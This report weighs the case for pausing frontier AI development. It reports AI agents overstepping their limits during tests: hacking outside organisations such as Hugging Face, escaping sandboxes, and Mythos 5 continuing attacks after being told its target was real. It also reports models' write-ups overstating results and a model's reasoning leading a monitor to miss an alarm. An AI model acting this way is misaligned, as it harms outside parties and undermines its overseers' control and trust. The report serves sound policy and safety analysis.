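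The institute accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and faulty instructions led some of them to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute reported that it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes them hard to explain as a misunderstanding about what was real. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

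It is hard to say how common such behavior is. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, but the settings were too different for a direct comparison. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents defying their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies. The cases described here all arose when someone had told a model to hack something, with safeguards off, so they are weaker evidence about what models do in ordinary use.

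### How much danger is there now?

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

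This is reassuring about July 2026 but much less so about later models. If a system is safe because it is not yet capable of great harm, that protection disappears as its capabilities improve.

Some company staff are already more worried. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The report does not say how many employees hold these views, and outsiders cannot inspect the models, but the employees can see systems that METR's July judgment does not cover.

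### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

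If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). They would have doubled between July, the date of Anthropic's risk claim, and METR's November report. A six-month pause that stopped the trend completely would delay roughly a threefold increase. These figures come largely from software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. A longer time horizon also does not by itself show that a model could escape its operators. But the Hugging Face agents did their damage over several days of continuous work, and that kind of persistence improves as time horizons lengthen.

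Recursive self-improvement is still only partial, but AI is doing more of the companies' research. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

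These shares are still too small to produce a runaway loop. If the 26% of work led by Claude took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumption, AI would have to do 90% of the work to produce the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. The growth in these shares since February is more striking than their size, but it could slow because the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

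Epoch AI, a research group, tested one of the hardest parts, having a new idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

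Epoch's result is consistent with the companies' figures, because a model can do much of the work in a project that people designed and still be poor at designing the next one. The result is a reason to think there is still some time before recursive self-improvement. It is a weak reason to expect slow progress overall, because METR's doubling time already includes whatever help researchers get from AI.

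### Was this an ordinary security failure?

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that developers are losing control of AI. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), she argues that people made every decision that led to the Hugging Face breach. They turned down the models' safety limits, designed the sandbox, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She calls each decision "reviewable and preventable" and accuses AI leaders of feigning helplessness about products they choose to keep building.

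Other critics have gone further and wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings, or with the disruption to OpenAI, which put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on hold.

Siskind's argument is much stronger, and the companies' findings support much of it. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes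 its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The argument explains the models' behavior less well. People made the breach possible, but no person decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Better monitoring might not catch everything. When Anthropic tried one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, and the monitor raised no alarm.

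Both readings can be true of the same event. A company can lose control of an AI system through its own mistakes, and the definitions of loss of control concern whether people can direct or stop the system, whoever is at fault. But the readings lead to different predictions. If the problem is ordinary security, incidents should become rare once companies isolate and monitor their models properly, and a model should stop when it learns that a target is real and off limits. If the problem is control, the behavior should persist under good security and clear instructions, and agents should get better at evading the people who try to stop them.

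Opus 4.7 fits the first prediction fairly well, because it responded to signs that an attack was unauthorized. The OpenAI agents seldom tried to deceive people, and Hugging Face could shut them out by revoking their access, which also fits the first prediction. Mythos 5 fits the second prediction better, because it kept attacking in AISI's replay after being told that its target was a real person.

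The most informative evidence will be whether breaches continue now that the companies have tightened their security. OpenAI, for example, requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Another breach under those conditions would be strong evidence against Siskind's view. A year with no reported breaches would support it, but only if someone had looked carefully for them, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

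### What each reading implies for a pause

If these incidents were ordinary security failures, the remedy is to secure the laboratories and hold companies responsible for what their models do. Siskind wants stronger federal oversight. A company might still need to stop briefly to make repairs, as OpenAI did. A long international pause would add little, because a careless company could keep mishandling the models it already had.

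If the models' behavior is the deeper problem, better security delays the danger but doesn't remove it. The same recklessness would do more harm in a more capable model, so there is a case for limiting capabilities until developers can show that their alignment methods work. METR's review suggests one possible condition for lifting such a limit, which is enough evidence to call the risk low even if the models were capable of catastrophic harm.

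Opponents of a pause can point to Anthropic's newer models, which behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated test. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to new training environments, so some progress on safety has come from continuing to build models. Supporters can answer that a 30% rate of severely harmful actions is still alarming. They can add that Anthropic never found a definitive cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it cannot be sure that its next model will be free of the fault.

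On either reading, a ban on training more capable models would not cover tests of existing models, and the attacks on outside organizations happened during such tests. Most pause proposals would have this testing continue, so a pause would need security rules for tests as well as limits on training.

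## When do rival states have reason to race, and when to pause?

An agreement to limit AI would hold only as long as each rival state preferred it to racing. Researchers study that choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Others describe it as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint if the other shows it and races only if it fears the other will.

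The two games require different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival is complying, so the treaty needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, a state has no reason to cheat if it is certain that its rival is complying, so the treaty mainly needs verification to give both sides that certainty.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where they do not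 care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to each team as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. The probability is zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1, two teams at maximum enmity face a 50% risk, and five such teams face an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, because winning is no longer worth any loss of safety. If two teams at maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

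In this model, some team always builds the AI, and a team loses no more from a disaster than the prize is worth. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A sole winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If both pause, each gets 60. A catastrophe subtracts 300 from each state's payoff, whoever causes it. Let q be the chance of catastrophe if one state races, and p the chance if both do.

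A state that races while its rival pauses gets 100 − 400q on average, because it wins 100 with probability 1 − q and loses 300 with probability q. If both race, each gets 50 − 350p on average, because each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −300q on average, because it cannot win but still suffers any catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Both race | Pause while the other races | Type of game |
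|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with one racer or two | 60 | 80 | 32.5 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% with one racer or two | 60 | 20 | −20 | −60 | Trust dilemma |
| 20% with one racer, 40% with two | 60 | 20 | −90 | −60 | Pausing is always best |

At a 5% risk, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 32.5 when they could have had 60 by both pausing. At 20%, each state should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 60 and racing yields 20, but if the rival races, pausing loses 60 and racing loses 20. Pausing is therefore better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to pause. When a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 40%, each state should pause even if the other does not.

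The two states are equally selfish in all three cases, and only their estimate of the danger changes. The dispute over racing is therefore largely about how high the risk is, how much second place is worth, and whether a second racer adds to the danger.

### How high does the risk have to be?

In the example, racing against a state that pauses stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 10%. That threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, puts it at 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure would be right only for someone who thinks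 a catastrophe is less bad than winning is good.

The essay treats a mutual pause as worth nothing to either side, but in the example above it is worth 60. That is why the tipping point is as low as 10%, even though a catastrophe is only three times as bad as winning is good. A state content with its present position has more reason to pause than one that thinks it is in decline.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which some country always develops AGI and each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with weaker safeguards. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and c is the shared loss from acceleration.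 Suppose x is 30% and first place is worth 100 more than second. A country then gains 20 by accelerating against a cautious rival, before subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe. If that loss is above 20, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each country does better to stay cautious if its rival does. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, a 7% risk is enough.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow for one state being ahead. Each state races or pauses, and there are three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss in which the rival wins but may share some benefits, and a catastrophe for everyone. The result depends on four variables:

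- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. They derive two thresholds for the cost, C, to each state. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when C is at least W(1 − e^−B)L/(1 − s) − 1. Even if its rival races, it should pause when C is at least sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1. Here B is the speed advantage from racing, (1 − s)/σ, and L is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice.

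For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between the two thresholds they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome.

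When one state is ahead, it may have reason to pause while the laggard has reason to race. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, C is 3, and W and σ are as before. The frontrunner should then pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard should keep racing unless C reaches about 3.6, so the laggard is harder to persuade to pause.

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but under their formulas, a pausing state can still win the race. In the uneven contest just described, the frontrunner has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while the laggard races. The model therefore supports slower and safer development better than it supports a real halt, in which the frontrunner would lose its lead.

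The 15% figure is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the risk were 5%, the lower threshold for evenly matched states would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9, and racing would be rational over a wider range. They argue that states increasingly see the potential harm as serious, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics, since a government can found a safety institute and still race.

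The risk at which restraint becomes rational is much higher if a disaster harms only the player who acted unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a disaster wipes out the unsafe player's winnings and does nothing to a safe player. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only stable outcome until the risk of disaster reaches about 52%, and safe play is the only stable outcome above 92%. Restraint becomes rational at lower risks when the catastrophe is shared and much worse than losing the race.

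### What is second place worth?

The value of second place affects how much trust a pause requires, but not the 10% tipping point in the example, because nobody comes second when both states pause. At a 20% risk, if the loser gets 0, a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will pause. That threshold falls to 37.5% if the loser gets 40, and rises to 80% if losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Fear of defeat can therefore make a pause fragile without turning the race into a prisoner's dilemma. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, second place also affects the tipping point, because the contest continues even when both sides are cautious.

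Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that second place is terrible. The case for racing, they point out, assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

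- A rival might attack the project before it was finished. It would hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
- A sudden advantage over every other military requires AI capabilities to grow extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling them. If control failed, the system could also overpower the state that built it.
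- Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, and a democracy might not survive that.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so verification could be far from perfect. The 11% depends on their assumption that mutual restraint is five times as valuable as winning alone. A leader who expected to be one of the few people controlling the system might value winning much more.

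In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question an assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the winner might not, states have less reason to race. To answer both arguments, supporters of racing must hold that AI will give a large enough advantage to justify the risk but develop gradually enough for people to keep control. This is plausible, since a state might, for example, gain a lasting edge in cyberwarfare from models well short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but it would have to know where to stop.

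### Does a second racer add to the danger?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race that has already begun, because a state whose rival is racing will suffer any catastrophe whether or not it races too. The harm is therefore the same either way, so the state's choice depends only on its chance of winning, which is zero if it waits.

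The second row of the table shows this effect. When both states face a 20% risk, a state whose rival is racing does 40 points better by racing than by pausing. That advantage would still be 40 points if a catastrophe meant losing 3,000 points instead of 300. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states race despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the winner of the race would still take everything.

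This result is compatible with a trust dilemma, in which racing is also the right response to a rival that races. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider states that can still choose whether to race. The cancellation explains why neither state would stop first, but it does not show that they couldn't stop together.

The cancellation also requires that the second racer add no risk. In the example, if one racer creates a 20% risk, a state whose rival is racing does best to pause once the two racing together would create a risk above about 31%. Two independent projects with a 20% risk each would create a combined risk of 36% (1 − 0.8²), even if competition led neither to cut corners.

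Whether to add the risks up this way depends on what happens after one side wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's safety matters. Roussel and colleagues also end the race at the first success, but they acknowledge that the loser might carry on and create a further risk. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that one accelerating country creates the whole risk, and say their results could change if a second country added to it. The claim that a country achieves nothing by stopping alone therefore depends heavily on a simplifying assumption.

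Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by having the winner share the prize. Liability would be easier to impose on companies than on states, since no court could make a victorious superpower pay. Sharing the prize makes second place more attractive, but the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise.

### Would leaders weigh the risk this way?

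Most of these models assume both states see the same danger. Suppose instead that one state in the example estimates the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The less worried state will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one should then race too. An agreement therefore depends on the least worried state. Even shared concern is not enough if each state thinks the other is unconcerned, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks.

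Officials may well put the risk below the tipping point, where states have reason to race. Only about a quarter of the US security practitioners in the AI Risk Barometer survey thought a mass-casualty AI catastrophe was at least 10% likely. The survey did not cover the risk from an all-out race, which could be higher, and many of the deaths respondents had in mind may have involved deliberate misuse rather than loss of control.

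Leaders may also discount a catastrophe that seems distant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, pausing always reduces a state's security if its rival continues, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on leaving catastrophe out of the formula, but the formula may still describe how some officials think. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that leaders may think this way because they see the loss of sovereignty as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only possible and further off.

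Even a state that takes extinction seriously might risk it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If US leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it, because that is the smaller risk. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

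Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead. The 10% tipping point in the example is about 33,000 times Compton's threshold. Compton also rejected the reasoning behind "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

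Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay near Compton's threshold of a three-in-a-million risk, but it would be hard to apply to AI. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence nearly as precisely as physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, so a government that insisted on that threshold would in practice be choosing an indefinite halt. Hendrycks and colleagues also date the atmospheric question to after Germany's defeat, when the scientists no longer had to fear a German bomb. Compton's caution is therefore limited evidence of what risk a government would accept during a race.

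### Companies and repeated choices

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between companies rather than states. Two companies care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. In the pacing outcome, a company that is ahead stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety level and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

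Selfish companies might therefore slow down without government help. Faster progress on safety makes this more likely, but Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast progress does not rule out a race. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a company that hides its internal models can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a practical problem because OpenAI and Anthropic each reportedly have internal models that are ahead of their public ones.

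Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model made a single choice and could not respond to one another. A team that knew a rival's capability could use that knowledge only to judge how much safety it had to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies react to each other over time, so one that sees its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

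A company could face a prisoner's dilemma even if its government faces a trust dilemma. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, whereas a government should also count its citizens' lives. A government can correct this by regulating its companies, but no higher authority can regulate rival states. But Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election every four years may favor short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

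States will also make this choice more than once. In many games, repetition encourages cooperation because each side can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that this can work for AI if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But the arrival of AGI ends their game, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. Root (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China, the two sides start by sabotaging each other, and repetition increases the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes cumulative existential risks.

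If Abraham and colleagues are right, states should negotiate while AGI still seems some way off. But the risk is hardest to demonstrate then, and a state that thinks the risk is low will prefer to race.

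## What is a pause for, and what forms have been proposed?

Supporters of a pause want more time for safety work, and want to remove the disadvantage a cautious developer faces if it slows down alone. Their proposals range from tools for slowing down later to a worldwide halt.

On METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months. If one developer stops for three months while its rivals continue, the rivals' models will be able to do tasks about 1.8 times as long as when the pause began (2^(3/3.6)). The cautious developer may lose customers and staff, and the world gets the more capable models almost as soon. If every developer stops for the same three months, none falls behind. According to Axios, leading American developers were converging in July 2026 on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

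Anthropic and OpenAI both took that position in June. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did. Four days later, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that commercial and national incentives "are hard to escape". They wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. If both companies mean what they say, they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared rule with reliable checks could be enough for both to slow down.

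A developer that promises to stop if others stop gives up nothing until they do. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of willingness, because the company stopped without any such assurance. It says it did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The pause also suggests that a leading company can withstand stopping alone for a while. A shared rule matters most for longer or repeated stops, and it has to cover nearly every developer near the frontier, since any left out would gain from the others' restraint.

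### What would developers do with the time?

One objection to a pause is that extra time is useless without a plan for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now examine misbehavior in current models, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. One reason for urgency is the Hugging Face breach, because Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

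The main use of a pause would be alignment research, including work on specific questions raised by the incidents of 2026, such as what caused the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Existing models could help answer them. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the experiment is some evidence that safety research could move quickly during a pause without stronger models.

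Outside evaluators could use a pause to learn how companies train and monitor their models, and defenders could use it to repair software. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important systems, a Claude model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and patching replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck. Each month without a more capable attacker would let defenders fix more of these flaws. Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

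Engineers can patch a known flaw in weeks, but nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and public debate has no natural end. A fixed six-month pause would therefore suit repairs better than alignment research. Pausing too early could also make a later pause harder to arrange, because people who saw no benefit from the first might refuse a second.

Companies might also use a pause to work on capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that labs limited in one stage of training could use the time to find better training methods. A pause that forbids only large training runs would allow this. The plan for a pause therefore has to include some restriction on research, or at least make resuming depend on safety progress rather than on a set date.

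### Stopping when a test fails

The 2023 proposal *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, ties the pause to evidence of danger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, add precautions and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions: a voluntary scheme backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, an arrangement in which developers share an auditor, and a legal duty.

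The scheme's main attraction is that it encourages honest testing. A company that has to stop alone whenever it finds a danger has a reason not to look very hard. If its rivals must stop as well, an honest test puts it at much less of a disadvantage. But a rival could then lose months of work because of another company's test result, so it would want to see the evidence. That evidence may include details of a dangerous model that the first company would rather keep secret.

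A scheme of this kind also needs someone other than the developer to decide whether a model has failed a test. OpenAI showed why when it said nothing about its own pause threshold after the Hugging Face breach.

### Asking for the option to slow down

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" its most advanced AI work, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The essay sets no test for when a pause should start. Some accounts, including Fortune (2026), described this as a call for an industrywide pause, which goes further than the quoted words. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic thought an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries took part.

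Anthropic left the hardest part, building such an arrangement, to others. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary endorsed the company's warning but argued that it understated the risks and the barriers to controlling AI.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on July 28, asked the US government to support international work on tools that would make a slowdown possible. These technical and institutional tools would be used to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). "Automated" refers to AI that does AI research, which was the signers' concern. They did not ask for tools to restrain every use of AI, or for anyone to slow down yet.

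Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counted 1,224 signers of the letter the day after publication. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Its modest request probably helped attract support, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that knowing how to do it would be useful.

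The AI safety advocate Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that most signers of the letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, because the opponents' idea of fast progress is fairly modest. If so, part of the dispute is about forecasts. Someone who doubts that AI can automate its own development will see no such acceleration to prevent, and will read the letter as a call for a pause.

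### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei turned pacing into a three-step plan in September:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess both finished models and the training process.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult (antitrust law is one obstacle).
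- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, having outside evaluators on site, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators do not slow development, but they would make a later limit much easier to enforce because they could see whether a company was secretly training a larger model. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have legal powers, however, while invited evaluators can see only what the company agrees to show them.

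In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three concern information: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier as a whole, would slow development directly. Legislation would fix the weakness in the September plan by giving embedded evaluators a right to be present.

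The two principles about speed require a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its compute. The first is closest to what Amodei wants to limit. But Anthropic's estimate of that share relies on its own models' ratings, and a company under a legal limit would have a reason to understate its models' contribution.

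### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To score a model, engineers run it on text it was not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39.

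Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, measured on the company's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table gives the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

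| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Altman and Brockman built on this eight days later. In their version, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin points out that they did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

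A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on training compute, which allows more capable models as training methods improve. More efficient methods usually lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would account for them. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many pacing schemes, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a given perplexity does not correspond to any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

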